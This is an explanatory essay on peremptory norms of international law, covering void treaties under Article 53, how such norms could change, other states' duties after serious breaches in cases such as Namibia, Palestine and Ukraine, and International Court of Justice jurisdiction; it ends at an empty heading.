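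Australia made a comparable statement against its own interests. In 1989 it agreed with Indonesia to share seabed resources off East Timor, which Indonesia was occupying, and Portugal sued Australia over the treaty. In its 1992 pleadings, Australia accepted that the treaty would be void if the Court found that it conflicted with a peremptory right of self-determination. The Court never decided the point, because Indonesia had not consented to its jurisdiction.

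The UN General Assembly has also challenged agreements on grounds of self-determination. Tladi reads a 1978 resolution as declaring the Camp David Accords, the framework for peace between Egypt and Israel, invalid to the extent that they conflicted with Palestinian self-determination. The resolution did not mention jus cogens, and under Article 53 a new treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm is entirely void, not just partly invalid. In 1981 and 1984 the Assembly declared investment agreements concerning Namibia illegal and called on states to end them. These resolutions show what many governments thought, but the Assembly has no power to annul a treaty.

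Courts can often avoid deciding whether a treaty is void by interpreting it narrowly. Under Conclusion 20, they should read other rules consistently with peremptory norms as far as possible. The International Law Commission gives the example of a 2016 judgment on a trade agreement between the European Union and Morocco, which controls most of Western Sahara. The EU's Court of Justice held that the agreement could not be understood as covering Western Sahara, because that would have conflicted with its people's right of self-determination. The agreement therefore remained in force but did not apply there. In 2024 the same court upheld the annulment of the EU decisions approving later agreements with Morocco, because the people of Western Sahara had not consented. It ruled under EU law and did not declare any treaty void under Article 53.

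Narrow readings also let courts avoid applying the rule that a single conflict with a peremptory norm voids the whole treaty. Tladi mentions an argument by Robert Barnidge, an American lawyer, that the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights is void because its opposition to Zionism conflicts with self-determination. If this were correct and the Charter could not be read differently, Article 53 would void Africa's main human rights treaty because of a few words in its preamble.

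### Deterrent or dead letter?

The rule may deter states from concluding treaties that conflict with peremptory norms, or states may not want such treaties anyway. The International Law Commission says that void treaties are rare because states do not generally conclude them, not because states reject the rule. This explains the lack of cases, but it does not show that Article 53 causes this restraint. Several scholars quoted by the Commission doubt that it does. Hilary Charlesworth and Christine Chinkin concluded in 1993 that the doctrine had had "little practical impact upon the operation of treaties".

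The Italian lawyer Antonio Cassese asked whether Article 53 had been "an outright flop", but suggested that it may have prevented some agreements. Lusted (2020), in *Treaties, Peremptory Norms and International Courts*, objects that this is very difficult to prove. She adds that states still leave treaties that protect the same values, as the United States did in 2019 with a 1987 treaty with Moscow banning a class of nuclear missiles. Her second point is weaker than her first. Leaving an arms control treaty may be dangerous, but it is not an agreement to commit aggression, so it is little evidence of whether Article 53 deters such agreements.

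Governments used to sign treaties of the kind now forbidden. In 1713 Britain obtained by treaty the right to supply enslaved Africans to Spain's American colonies, and in 1939 Germany and the Soviet Union divided eastern Europe between them in a secret protocol. Treaties for supplying slaves disappeared when states turned against the slave trade, long before the 1969 Vienna Convention. The men who negotiated the 1939 protocol did not expect a court to enforce it, and would probably not have cared that it was void. A government also does not need a treaty with another state to torture its own prisoners.

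The Commission's commentary on Article 53 gives no example of a government dropping or rewriting a draft treaty because the original would have been void. Such a case would be good evidence of deterrence. The American memorandum and the Australian pleadings do show that government lawyers take the rule seriously when a treaty becomes controversial. But the ban on the conduct itself probably explains most of the restraint, and making treaties void seems to add little. Nullity may matter more for preserving the norm, because a group of states cannot use a void treaty as a legal step towards changing it.

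### What 150 states cannot do

Suppose that 150 of the UN's 193 members sign a treaty allowing a state to punish a neighbour that has sponsored terrorism by annexing part of its territory. The treaty is void from the moment it is concluded because it conflicts with the ban on aggression. Article 53 prevents even a majority this large from contracting out of the norm, and the signatories cannot give up its protection even among themselves.

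The signatories might argue that their numbers show the international community has accepted a new norm. 150 states from every region could perhaps count as a very large and representative majority. But they would have to accept the new rule as peremptory, and their treaty merely grants a permission. Hardly anyone would want the permission itself to be peremptory, because then no two states could validly agree to renounce punitive conquest between themselves. A more plausible replacement would be a narrower ban that still absolutely forbade aggression against any state except sponsors of terrorism. States would have to accept both the exception and the remaining ban as part of a new peremptory norm.

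Suppose the 150 states give up on the treaty and start behaving as if the rule existed. Ordinary custom can change this way. In 1945 the United States claimed the resources of the seabed off its coasts beyond its territorial waters. Other countries made similar claims, and within about two decades coastal states' rights over the continental shelf were established law. But under Conclusion 14, a new custom that conflicts with a peremptory norm "does not come into existence", so every punitive conquest would still be a breach, even if most governments had begun to approve.

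A rule replacing a peremptory norm would have to be peremptory from the start. The International Law Commission explains that states would need to follow the practice and accept it as law, and the international community would have to accept it as peremptory "at the same time". The Commission calls this threshold "very high". Normally a norm can become ordinary law first and peremptory later, as the ban on torture did. A replacement cannot do this, because the existing norm prevents a conflicting rule from becoming ordinary law.

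Lawyers disagree about how much harder this makes change. Tladi, in *Between Stability and Responsiveness in International Law*, describes the threshold as incredibly high and thinks it partly explains why the ban on the use of force has not changed despite repeated calls to loosen it. Thomas Kleinlein, in *Change of Peremptory Norms of General International Law (Jus Cogens)*, argues that the threshold is high but not categorically different from the one for ordinary general law, which also requires widespread and representative support. He is right that the number of states needed may not differ much, but the greater obstacle is that support cannot build up legally over time, because any government that acts before the norm has changed breaks the law.

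### Must change begin with a breach?

Article 53 expressly allows peremptory norms to change, but states seem able to change them only by committing the worst kind of breach, perhaps many times. A new custom permitting punitive conquest, for example, would require actual conquests. The existing norm forbids every such conquest and requires other states not to recognise the results. A conquering government would also have to believe that its conquest was lawful when it was not.

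One reply is that states could act by treaty instead. Kleinlein notes that the Commission's work in the 1960s assumed that change would most probably come through a general multilateral treaty. Almost all governments could meet, adopt a narrower ban on aggression and declare that no state may derogate from it. If they accepted the new norm as peremptory when they concluded the treaty, it would replace the old one immediately, without any state first having to invade another. Kleinlein adds that peremptory status depends on acceptance and not on practice, so governments could establish it by what they say.

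This seems the best answer in principle, but a treaty binds only the states that join it, ratification can take years, and the Commission found little practice of treaty provisions serving as the basis for peremptory norms. The Greek lawyer Christos Rozakis argued in 1976 that if a large majority of states joined a treaty that contradicted an old peremptory norm, one would have to assume that they meant to change the law. He called the requirement that the new norm have the same character "totally unrealistic". His view avoids the paradox, but it would let the 150 states in the example succeed and would greatly weaken the protection in Article 53.

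The Commission now expects peremptory norms to change mainly through custom, with states accepting a new norm as peremptory at the same moment it becomes custom. This satisfies the wording of Article 53, but the new custom would still require earlier practice that breaks the old norm. Some scholars whom Kleinlein cites consider change through custom hardly conceivable.

States might also withdraw their acceptance without adopting a replacement. Kleinlein suggests that the word "modified" in Article 53 could cover only changes to a norm's content, not its disappearance. On this reading, if states stopped regarding the ban on aggression as peremptory, it would survive as an ordinary rule, which they could change in the usual ways. The German scholar Stefan Kadelbach thinks this reading contradicts the article's clear wording.

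Kadelbach's objection matters because withdrawal could be far easier than replacement. Suppose, for illustration, that a very large majority meant 80 per cent of states, or 155 out of 193. If all 193 accepted a norm and its status required continuing acceptance at that level, 39 withdrawals would be enough to end its protection. Those 39 states would be far too few to create a replacement. Requiring a very large majority to withdraw would protect the norm much better, but Article 53 does not settle which requirement applies.

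Reinterpreting a peremptory norm is the easiest way to change it and the hardest to control. Article 53 restricts formal modification, but governments can keep a norm's name and change what they think it covers. Kleinlein gives the example of American officials after 2001, who argued for a higher threshold for torture and a requirement of specific intent. Other governments have claimed broader rights of self-defence against armed groups abroad. A government can make either argument without rejecting the norm or proposing an amendment.

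Kleinlein proposes a presumption against change that would apply to interpretations as well as formal amendments. The further a new reading departs from the accepted meaning, the more evidence of support its advocates would need. He admits that the presumption's basis and how it would work in practice need further study. Tladi agrees that peremptory status strictly limits change by interpretation. But without a court that must hear the dispute, each government initially judges for itself whether it has exceeded those limits.

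### Has any norm been repealed?

Neither Kleinlein nor Tladi names a peremptory norm that states have repealed or replaced. The closest thing to a removal is a change in the Commission's lists of these norms, such as its replacement of the ban on the use of force with the narrower ban on aggression. But the latest list is not exhaustive, so an omission does not show that a norm has lost its status, and the Commission has no power to repeal one.

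This record is encouraging but does not prove much. States adopted Article 53 only in 1969, and no large majority has since tried to abolish one of the listed norms, so the amendment rule may be a strong barrier or may not have been seriously tested. Efforts to loosen the ban on force come closest to such a test, but their supporters have mostly argued for exceptions and new interpretations rather than for openly replacing the ban.

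### Unamendable clauses in constitutions

Some national constitutions go further than Article 53 and forbid certain amendments. Article 79(3) of Germany's Basic Law, adopted in 1949 after the Nazi dictatorship, protects human dignity, democracy, the federal system and other principles from amendment, even by a unanimous parliament. In his book *Unconstitutional Constitutional Amendments* (2017), the scholar Yaniv Roznai surveys such clauses around the world and finds them in more than half of the constitutions adopted between 1989 and 2013.

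Roznai explains these limits by distinguishing the people, who create a constitution, from the institutions to which they delegate the power to amend it. A parliament with delegated power cannot destroy the constitution's basic principles, but the people can replace the constitution. Germany's Basic Law, for example, ceases to apply under Article 146 when the German people freely adopt a new constitution. Under the international rule, the 150 states in the example are like a parliament exceeding its powers, and the international community of states as a whole is like the people. But the international community has no agreed way of voting, whereas a people can hold a referendum or elect a constituent assembly.

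The main difference is that a constitution usually has a court to enforce it. Germany's Federal Constitutional Court can review whether an amendment violates Article 79(3). In 2004 it upheld an amendment allowing the police to bug homes, but interpreted it narrowly and struck down much of the law implementing it. A government planning an amendment knows that the court may review it and that other institutions will obey the ruling. States can often avoid court review, however, when they plan a treaty that conflicts with a peremptory norm.

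Courts cannot always be relied on to enforce an unamendable clause. The French constitution forbids amendments to the republican form of government, but in 2003 the Constitutional Council held that it had no power to review constitutional amendments. The French clause therefore depends on politicians and voters to respect it, which makes it a closer parallel to a peremptory norm than the German one. The Honduran constitution barred presidents from seeking re-election and forbade any amendment of that ban, but the Supreme Court set the ban aside in 2015, and the sitting president won a second term in 2017.

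### Correcting a mistaken norm

Entrenchment can protect bad rules as well as good ones. Article V of the US Constitution prohibited any amendment before 1808 that would have let Congress ban the import of enslaved people. That protection had an expiry date, but peremptory norms have none. Wide agreement also does not guarantee that a norm is right. In the nineteenth century, most governments accepted conquest as a lawful way to acquire territory, and a system that entrenched their shared convictions might have entrenched the right of conquest.

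The present design leaves room for correction. Almost all states could agree on a replacement norm, and the International Law Commission accepts that the values behind the norms may change. For smaller errors, courts and governments can adjust a norm's scope by interpretation. States can also leave a norm in place and decline to punish a breach they consider justified. An independent commission chaired by Richard Goldstone and Carl Tham took a similar view of NATO's 1999 intervention in Kosovo, calling it illegal but legitimate.

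These corrections all have drawbacks. Universal agreement could take decades, and governments with bad motives can also interpret the norms loosely. Tolerating a breach may help in one emergency, but it leaves the next government unsure of what it may do. The high threshold for peremptory status can also exclude good norms. Tladi thinks the ban on gender discrimination and some environmental rules deserve that status more than is generally accepted, while the ban on piracy owes its recognised status to history.

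The harm a mistaken norm would do depends largely on what it forbids. Humanitarian intervention is the hardest case on the current list. If the whole ban on force is peremptory, an exception for stopping genocide would need near-universal agreement in advance, including from governments that fear becoming targets. That requirement also makes it harder for a powerful state to turn a false humanitarian claim into a general licence to invade. The problem is less serious for a ban on torture, because a government that obeys it can still question suspects and defend its population by other means.

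## What every other state must do after a serious breach

When a state breaks a peremptory norm, any other state may demand that it stop. If the breach is serious, every other state must also cooperate to end it, refuse to recognise its results as lawful and give no help in maintaining them. These rules are in Articles 40, 41 and 48 of the International Law Commission's 2001 Articles on State Responsibility, and the Commission restated them in Conclusions 17 to 19 of its 2022 text on peremptory norms. Neither text is a treaty, so the rules bind states only as far as they have become customary law.

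### Who may complain, and about what

Normally, only an injured state can hold another state responsible. If one country breaks a fishing agreement with its neighbour, for example, a third country has no claim. Peremptory norms work differently because they create obligations erga omnes, which each state owes to the international community as a whole. The International Court of Justice described such obligations in 1970, and its examples included the bans on aggression, genocide and slavery.

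If one state invades its neighbour, a government on the other side of the world may demand that the invader stop, promise not to do it again and compensate the victim, but it cannot claim compensation for itself. That government may also be able to sue if a court has jurisdiction.

The further duties begin only when a breach is serious, meaning it involves a "gross or systematic failure" to meet the obligation. A gross failure is flagrant in its intensity or effects, while a systematic one is organised and deliberate. One police officer who tortures a suspect breaks a peremptory norm, but a network of torture centres is a much clearer case of a serious breach. Aggression and genocide nearly always qualify because of their scale.

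The Commission wanted this threshold so that minor cases would not trivialise the duties. No institution has to decide whether a breach meets it, and Herbert (2023), in *(Ir-)Relevance of ius cogens?*, objects that this leaves each government to judge for itself. He would drop the threshold, as Brazil, Poland, South Africa and others have suggested, and expect states to respond more strongly to worse breaches. But governments that now disagree about whether a breach is serious would then disagree about how strongly to respond.

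### The duty to cooperate

The duty to cooperate is the most demanding because it requires states to act, not merely to refrain from acting. In 2001 the International Law Commission admitted that this duty might not yet be law, but by 2022 the Commission considered it recognised. Herbert examined the Commission's evidence and found it weak. Of the eighteen UN resolutions cited, nine dated from before 2001 and four concerned Russia's war in Ukraine. The other five came from the Security Council and the Human Rights Council, which have too few members to show what states in general do.

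Herbert also cites the 2003 invasion of Iraq, which he considers a war of aggression by the United States. Other governments did not work together to end it, and the Security Council soon supported further American involvement there. Israel, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States deny that the duty to cooperate is existing law.

Herbert nevertheless thinks the reaction to Russia's 2022 invasion helped to establish a narrower duty to cooperate within international organisations. He does not extend this duty to sanctions, because most governments in Africa, Asia and Latin America adopted few or none. His conclusion is plausible, but voting for a UN resolution requires little of a government, and a government may condemn an invasion without believing that the law obliges it to.

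The Commission reasons that if an international organisation has discretion to act against a serious breach, its members must try to use that discretion to end the breach. This would seem to restrict the veto in the Security Council, and the legal scholar Rana Moustafa Essawy has argued for such a restriction. The permanent members have not behaved as if the veto were restricted in this way. On 30 September 2022, for example, Russia vetoed a draft resolution that condemned its own attempt to annex four Ukrainian regions.

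### Countermeasures by states that were not injured

Any government can respond to a breach with unfriendly but lawful acts, such as cutting aid or expelling diplomats. A countermeasure is an otherwise unlawful act, such as suspending a treaty, that a state takes to press a wrongdoer to comply. It must be proportionate and must not involve force. It also cannot breach a peremptory norm, so a state may not answer genocide with genocide. An injured state may take countermeasures, but lawyers disagree about whether other states may.

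In 1998 European governments banned Yugoslav flights in response to the repression in Kosovo. Britain's aviation treaty with Yugoslavia required twelve months' notice. Britain at first planned to give it, but then stopped the flights immediately, saying that President Slobodan Milošević had forfeited his government's right to notice because of his human rights record. Yugoslavia called the measures unlawful.

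The Commission reviewed this episode and several others, including the 1978 American trade embargo on Idi Amin's Uganda. It found the practice sparse and limited to a small group of states, and decided not to settle the question. Article 54 says only that uninjured states may take "lawful measures", without specifying whether these include countermeasures. States must therefore cooperate by lawful means without being sure that some of the strongest peaceful means are lawful.

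Practice has grown since then. In 2022 Western governments froze about $300 billion of the Russian central bank's reserves. International law normally gives a foreign central bank's property strong protection, so the freeze may be lawful only as a countermeasure. Martin Dawidowicz argued in *Third-Party Countermeasures in International Law* (2017) that practice supports a right for uninjured states to take countermeasures. But large majorities in the General Assembly, made up mainly of developing countries, regularly condemn unilateral economic coercion. Their resolutions do not specifically address responses to aggression or genocide, so they do not rule out such a right, but they make it hard to say that states generally accept one.

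Confiscating the reserves would be harder to justify than freezing them, because states should be able to reverse a countermeasure once the wrongdoer complies. In December 2025 European Union leaders could not agree on a loan to Ukraine backed by the frozen reserves, partly because Belgium, where most of the reserves are held, feared legal and financial liability. They agreed instead to borrow jointly and lend Ukraine €90 billion.

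### What non-recognition forbids

A state that conquers territory usually wants other states to accept its title, so that it can sign treaties for the territory and sell its resources without legal challenge. Non-recognition denies it that acceptance. The policy is older than the doctrine of peremptory norms. In 1932 the American secretary of state, Henry Stimson, announced that the United States would not recognise Japan's gains in Manchuria. Most members of the League of Nations took the same position, but Japan stayed in Manchuria until its defeat in 1945.

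The rule had its clearest success after Iraq annexed Kuwait in August 1990. The Security Council declared the annexation void, and no state recognised it. Iraq also dissolved Kuwait's national airline by decree and transferred its aircraft to Iraqi Airways. When the Kuwaiti company sued in London, the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, refused in 2002 to give the decree any legal effect. But it took a military coalition, authorised by the Council, to force Iraq out of Kuwait.

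States must avoid formal recognition and conduct that implies it, such as signing a treaty with the occupier that covers the occupied land. As Herbert explains, they may go on trading with the wrongdoer and keep an embassy in its capital. Non-recognition also should not harm the people who live in the territory. For example, other states should still accept an occupier's records of births, deaths and marriages, because otherwise residents might be unable to prove who their parents are.

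The separate duty not to assist covers practical help in maintaining the situation the breach created. Herbert considers Belarus, which let Russian forces use its territory, a clear case of assistance. It is less clear whether a country that buys Russian oil is also assisting. Herbert notes that European states approved €346 million in arms exports to Russia between 2015 and 2020, after Russia had seized Crimea.

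### Namibia and the Palestinian territory

South Africa governed Namibia under a League of Nations mandate until the UN General Assembly terminated the mandate in 1966. South Africa stayed and imposed apartheid there. In 1971 the International Court of Justice advised, by 13 votes to 2, that South Africa's presence was illegal. It also advised, by 11 votes to 4, that UN members must recognise the illegality and avoid any dealings with South Africa that implied its presence was lawful.

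Governments withheld recognition much more consistently than they withheld help. When South Africa declared Transkei, one of its black "homelands", independent in 1976, no other state recognised it. Yet Britain kept buying uranium from Namibia's Rössing mine, and Britain, France and the United States vetoed mandatory sanctions over Namibia. Namibia became independent in 1990, after a long war and a settlement that also provided for Cuban troops to leave Angola. Non-recognition kept South Africa from gaining legal title to Namibia, but there is little reason to think it could have ended the occupation alone.

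In 2004 the Court advised, by 14 votes to 1, that Israel's construction of a barrier in the occupied West Bank was unlawful. It also advised, by 13 to 2, that other states must not recognise the resulting situation or help to maintain it. The General Assembly demanded compliance by 150 votes to 6, with 10 abstentions, but Israel kept building. Judge Pieter Kooijmans, who voted against the finding on other states' duties, said he had great difficulty understanding what a duty not to recognise an illegal fact involved.

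Twenty years later the International Court of Justice (2024) noted reports that Israel's settlement policy had expanded since that opinion. It found that Israel had annexed large parts of the Palestinian territory and that its entire presence there was unlawful. The judges voted 11 to 4 that the presence was unlawful and 12 to 3 that all states and international organisations have a duty not to recognise the situation (Becker, 2025).

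On 18 September 2024 the General Assembly demanded, by 124 votes to 14 with 43 abstentions, that Israel leave the occupied Palestinian territories within twelve months. The vote is an imperfect measure of support for the duties, because New Zealand voted in favour despite considering the deadline "frankly unrealistic", while Switzerland abstained despite having no doubt that the occupation was illegal (United Nations, 2024). The Assembly also asked states to move towards ending imports from the settlements and to stop transferring arms to Israel that it might use in the territories (Dawn, *UNGA demands Israel end ‘unlawful’ presence in Palestinian territories within 12 months*, 2024).

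Israel had not withdrawn by the September 2025 deadline, and that August it had approved a large settlement project east of Jerusalem. Slovenia and Spain banned imports from the settlements that year. Britain, France, Canada and Australia recognised a Palestinian state, but the United States remained Israel's main arms supplier. As with Namibia, governments agreed much more widely on the territory's legal status than on measures that required sacrifices from them.

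### Russia's annexations in Ukraine

After Russia annexed Crimea in 2014, the General Assembly called on states not to recognise any change in Crimea's status. The vote was 100 to 11, with 58 abstentions. Support for later resolutions on the issue fell, and by December 2021 only 62 states voted in favour.

The full-scale invasion reversed this decline. In March 2022 the Assembly condemned it by 141 votes to 5, with 35 abstentions, according to Herbert. In October 2022, after Russia claimed to have annexed the Donetsk, Luhansk, Kherson and Zaporizhzhia regions, the Assembly rejected the annexations by 143 to 5, again with 35 abstentions. Fewer states supported measures with practical consequences, with 93 voting to suspend Russia from the Human Rights Council and 94 voting for a resolution on reparations.

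Formal recognition has been rare. North Korea and Syria recognised Donetsk and Luhansk as independent states in 2022, shortly before Russia announced it was annexing them. China abstained on the October resolution and bought more Russian oil, but in the decade after 2014 it never recognised even Crimea as Russian. This is evidence for the rule, because China had good political reasons to please Moscow.

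American policy then changed. In February 2025 the United States voted with Russia against an Assembly resolution that reaffirmed Ukraine's territorial integrity. The resolution passed by 93 votes to 18, with 65 abstentions. Under a 28-point American peace plan that became public that November, other countries, including the United States, would recognise Crimea, Donetsk and Luhansk as "de facto" Russian. A revised 20-point draft that Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, presented in December treated the front line as a de facto line of contact and left the fate of the Donetsk region unresolved.

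The words "de facto" matter, because a government can acknowledge who controls a territory without accepting that the control is lawful. But another part of the November plan comes much closer to what the rule forbids. It required Ukrainian troops to leave part of Donetsk, which other countries would then recognise as belonging to Russia.

Opinions differ on whether Ukraine could make such a transfer lawful by agreeing to it. Herbert thinks a peace treaty could change the border, because non-recognition exists to stop conquest from becoming lawful over time, whereas here the treaty would create the new title. He adds that the duty of non-recognition is not itself peremptory, so states can agree to depart from it. But the separate rule against treaties procured by unlawful force could still make the settlement void. The Commission also took the view in 2001 that a victim's consent, if the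 wrongdoer induced it, cannot override the international community's interest in a just settlement.

Herbert's reading would make wars easier to end, but it would also reward an aggressor for fighting until the victim signs. A ceasefire that leaves legal title unresolved would stop the fighting without giving the aggressor that reward, at least for a time, though a government that wants final borders may not accept it.

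### The Golan Heights and Western Sahara

Israel captured the Golan Heights from Syria in 1967 and extended its law there in 1981. The Security Council unanimously declared the extension void, with the United States voting in favour. In March 2019 President Donald Trump recognised the Golan Heights as part of Israel. Britain, France and Germany refused to do the same, but the Biden administration left the recognition in place.

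Recognition of Morocco's claim to Western Sahara has spread further. The United States recognised Moroccan sovereignty in December 2020, as part of a deal in which Morocco established relations with Israel. Israel did the same in 2023, and in 2024 France said that the territory's present and future lay under Moroccan sovereignty. In October 2025 the Security Council voted by eleven to none to back talks based on Morocco's plan for autonomy under its own sovereignty.

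The Council had never declared Morocco's presence a serious breach of a peremptory norm, so these governments could describe their policy as support for a negotiated settlement. That description is hard to reconcile with self-determination unless the people of Western Sahara can freely accept or reject the settlement. Western Sahara is probably a more worrying precedent than the Golan Heights, where the United States acted almost alone, because it suggests that an occupier can wait several decades and win over important governments one at a time.

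### Do great powers and their allies escape?

The rule applies to every state, but its enforcement depends on who commits the breach. Iraq lost Kuwait within seven months of invading it. The United States faced no comparable response when it invaded Iraq, and it has often used its veto to shield Israel. Russia can veto any Security Council measure over Ukraine. Critics conclude that other states fulfil their duties only when the state in breach is weak or lacks powerful allies.

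States can withhold recognition without a decision by the Security Council, so no veto can prevent it. Even partial non-recognition can cause economic harm. In August 2014 the Russian budget airline Dobrolet, which flew to Crimea, had to stop operating after EU sanctions led European companies to cancel its aircraft leases and insurance. Only Turkey recognises the Turkish Republic of Northern Cyprus, which declared independence in 1983. Airlines cannot fly there directly from Britain, and its exporters have had great difficulty selling to the European Union.

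Non-recognition can also preserve a legal claim until political conditions change, even against a superpower. The United States never recognised the Soviet Union's 1940 annexation of Estonia, Latvia and Lithuania, and let their diplomatic missions stay open. When the three countries regained independence in 1991, they did so as states whose legal existence had continued, not as breakaway Soviet provinces.

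These examples show that a powerful state can face consequences, but not that the consequences are severe enough to deter it. Russia kept Crimea after 2014 and invaded Ukraine again eight years later. Selective enforcement may also weaken the rule, since a government that sees its rivals' allies go unpunished has less reason to make sacrifices when the next breach occurs. The reply therefore supports the claim that non-recognition is better than nothing, but not the much stronger claim that it protects all states equally.

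### Forced labour: a test without territory

Most of these cases concern land, where it is fairly clear what other states must refuse to recognise. The German lawyer Stefan Talmon has questioned whether the duties make sense for other breaches. A government that tortures prisoners usually denies it and does not ask anyone to accept the torture as lawful.

Courts have found at least one use for these duties. In 2005 the House of Lords held that British tribunals could not admit evidence that foreign officials had obtained by torture. Lord Bingham, one of the judges, cited Article 41 and reasoned that states should reject the fruits of torture. The ruling removed one benefit that a torturing government could offer its partners, though it did not free any prisoners.

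The European Union will soon test a similar idea on a much larger scale. Its Forced Labour Regulation prohibits companies from selling in the EU, or exporting from it, goods made with forced labour anywhere in the world. Berkes (2026), in *Article 41 ARSIWA in Action?* (ARSIWA refers to the Articles on State Responsibility), argues that the Regulation may be particularly well suited to implementing the duties of non-recognition and non-assistance. The European Commission published guidelines and opened a public database of forced-labour risks on 30 June 2026, and enforcement begins on 14 December 2027.

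The argument is clearest for the duty not to assist. If a government forces people to pick cotton, foreign buyers help to pay for the scheme, and a ban takes away some of that income. But Article 41 applies only to a serious breach by a state, whereas the Regulation covers forced labour by anyone, including private firms inside the EU. The International Labour Organization estimated in 2022 that states imposed about 3.9 million of the world's 27.6 million cases of forced labour. Forced labour is also broader than slavery, and the International Law Commission's list includes the ban on slavery but not a ban on forced labour.

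Applying the Regulation could still fulfil the duty in some cases, even though the text does not mention it, depending on how the authorities use it. They will have to prove that forced labour went into a product, which is difficult when the government responsible controls access to the workplace. An American law in force since 2022 avoids this problem for goods from Xinjiang, in western China, by presuming that forced labour was involved unless the importer proves otherwise. If EU authorities act only against small private suppliers, the Regulation's use will provide little evidence about the duties of states. Bans on goods from a government-run labour programme would be a better test, although the producers might sell to countries without similar rules instead.

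## Courts that need consent: what they can and cannot decide

A peremptory norm binds every state, but the International Court of Justice cannot hear a case about one unless the states in dispute have accepted its jurisdiction. The Court has applied this rule even to allegations of genocide. In November 2026 it found for the first time that a state, Myanmar, had committed genocide, and it could do so only because Myanmar had joined a treaty that lets other members sue.

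### Congo's case against Rwanda

States accept the Court's jurisdiction in three main ways. They can agree to submit a particular dispute, join a treaty that sends disputes about it to the Court, or declare in advance that they accept jurisdiction generally. About 75 states have made such a declaration, many with exceptions. Of the five permanent members of the Security Council, only the United Kingdom has one in force.

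In 2002 the Democratic Republic of the Congo sued Rwanda at the International Court of Justice. Rwanda's army had been fighting on Congolese territory since 1998, and Congo accused it of massacres, rape and genocide. Rwanda had made no general declaration accepting the Court's jurisdiction. It was a party to the 1948 Genocide Convention, and Article IX lets a party take a dispute to the Court, but Rwanda had excluded that article by a reservation when it joined. Congo argued that a state could not use a reservation to escape scrutiny for breaching a peremptory norm.

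The Court dismissed the case in February 2006 by 15 votes to 2. It had no doubt that the ban on genocide is peremptory, but it held that this status does not by itself give it jurisdiction. Rwanda's reservation left its duty not to commit genocide intact and excluded only one way of enforcing it. No peremptory norm obliges states to accept the Court's jurisdiction, so the reservation did not conflict with one.

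Congo had also sued Uganda over the same war, and Uganda had accepted the Court's general jurisdiction in 1963. In 2005 the Court found that Uganda had violated the ban on the use of force, and in 2022 it ordered Uganda to pay $325 million. The Court could rule on Uganda's conduct but not Rwanda's because only Uganda had consented to its jurisdiction.

Five of the judges who agreed to dismiss the case against Rwanda wrote separately that it was a very grave matter for a state to be able to use a reservation to shield itself from a genocide claim. Rwanda withdrew its reservation in 2008. China and the United States have kept theirs, so neither can face a genocide case at the Court without agreeing to it.

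The consent rule has a practical defence. Some governments might not have joined the Genocide Convention if they could not have opted out of the Court's jurisdiction, and the Court relies on governments to carry out its rulings. These are reasons to tolerate the gap in jurisdiction, but they do not help the victims of a state that has opted out.

### Germany, Italy and immunity

Victims can also try to sue a foreign state in a national court, but the rule of state immunity generally bars one country's courts from judging another state's official acts.

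German forces seized Luigi Ferrini in Italy in August 1944 and deported him to Germany as a forced labourer. In 2004 Italy's Court of Cassation held that Germany had no immunity for such crimes, and many other victims then sued. Italian courts also let Greek claimants enforce a Greek judgment against Germany for the 1944 massacre of 218 civilians by German soldiers in the village of Distomo. The claimants registered a charge against Villa Vigoni, a German-owned cultural centre on Lake Como.

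Germany took Italy to the International Court of Justice in 2008 under a European treaty on settling disputes. Germany admitted that the wartime acts were unlawful and contested only the Italian courts' power to judge them. Italy replied that the acts had breached peremptory norms, that these norms outrank the ordinary customary rule of immunity, and that the victims had no other remedy.

In February 2012 the Court ruled for Germany by 12 votes to 3. It distinguished substantive rules, which determine whether conduct is lawful, from procedural rules, which determine whether a particular court may judge it. An Italian judge who grants Germany immunity applies a procedural rule and does not treat a massacre as lawful. Immunity therefore does not conflict with the substantive ban on murdering civilians, and the ban's higher rank does not override immunity. The Court added that granting immunity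 does not recognise or assist a serious breach.

Critics think the distinction is too convenient. In his dissent, Judge Antônio Augusto Cançado Trindade argued that a state cannot claim immunity after committing grave crimes, because victims' rights mean little without access to a court. Christos Rozakis, by then a judge of the European Court of Human Rights, and five colleagues had made a related argument in 2001, when that court upheld Kuwait's immunity from a torture claim by nine votes to eight. They reasoned that a lower rule cannot have any legal effect that obstructs a higher one, whether lawyers call that effect procedural or substantive.

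The 2012 ruling is more faithful to the idea of derogation than its critics are, because a treaty authorising torture would give states permission to torture, whereas immunity does not. But the critics are right that immunity can leave victims without a remedy when no other court is available. Germany had excluded many Italian military prisoners from its compensation scheme. The Court called this a matter of surprise and regret, but could offer them only the hope of further negotiations. Removing immunity would also be risky, since the courts of rival states could then judge each other's governments and seize their property.

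In 2014, Italy's Constitutional Court refused to apply the ruling inside Italy, on the ground that it denied victims access to justice. Germany sued again in 2022, and Italy created a fund to pay the victims from its own budget. South Korean courts have since denied Japan immunity in cases over the sexual slavery of Korean women during the Second World War. A general exception to immunity for breaches of peremptory norms would need much wider support than that of courts in two or three countries.

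### Suing under a treaty

Belgium could sue Senegal because both countries belonged to the 1984 Convention against Torture, which requires members to prosecute or extradite suspected torturers and allows disputes to go to the Court. Hissène Habré, who ruled Chad from 1982 to 1990, had lived in Senegal since losing power, and Senegal had neither tried him for torture nor sent him to Belgium for trial.

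The Court held in July 2012 that every party to the Convention against Torture has a legal interest in seeing the others comply, so Belgium did not have to show that it had been injured. It ordered Senegal to prosecute Habré without further delay unless it extradited him. Senegal set up a special court with the African Union, which sentenced Habré to life imprisonment in 2016. To win, Belgium needed both the treaty clause that gave the Court jurisdiction and the right of an uninjured state to sue, because the peremptory status of the torture ban would not have been enough alone.

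The Gambia used the same combination in November 2019, when it accused Myanmar of genocide against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority. According to the Global Centre for the Responsibility to Protect's *The Concluding Stage of The Gambia v Myanmar Genocide Case*, no uninjured state had brought a case under the Genocide Convention before. Myanmar had not excluded Article IX, but it argued that Bangladesh, which had taken in most of the refugees, was the state with a real grievance. Bangladesh's own reservation to that article prevented it from suing. The International Court of Justice rejected Myanmar's objections by 15 votes to 1 in a preliminary judgment, *The Gambia v. Myanmar* (2022).

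This route is narrow, because the Court can rule only on breaches of the treaty. No treaty in force gives it similar jurisdiction over crimes against humanity in general, and states do not plan to negotiate one until 2028 and 2029. No such treaty covers aggression either, so when Russia invaded in 2022, Ukraine sued under the Genocide Convention, arguing that Russia had used false allegations of genocide as a pretext. In February 2024 the Court agreed to decide whether Ukraine had committed genocide, as Russia alleged, but found that it had no jurisdiction over the invasion.

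### The judgment of 19 November 2026

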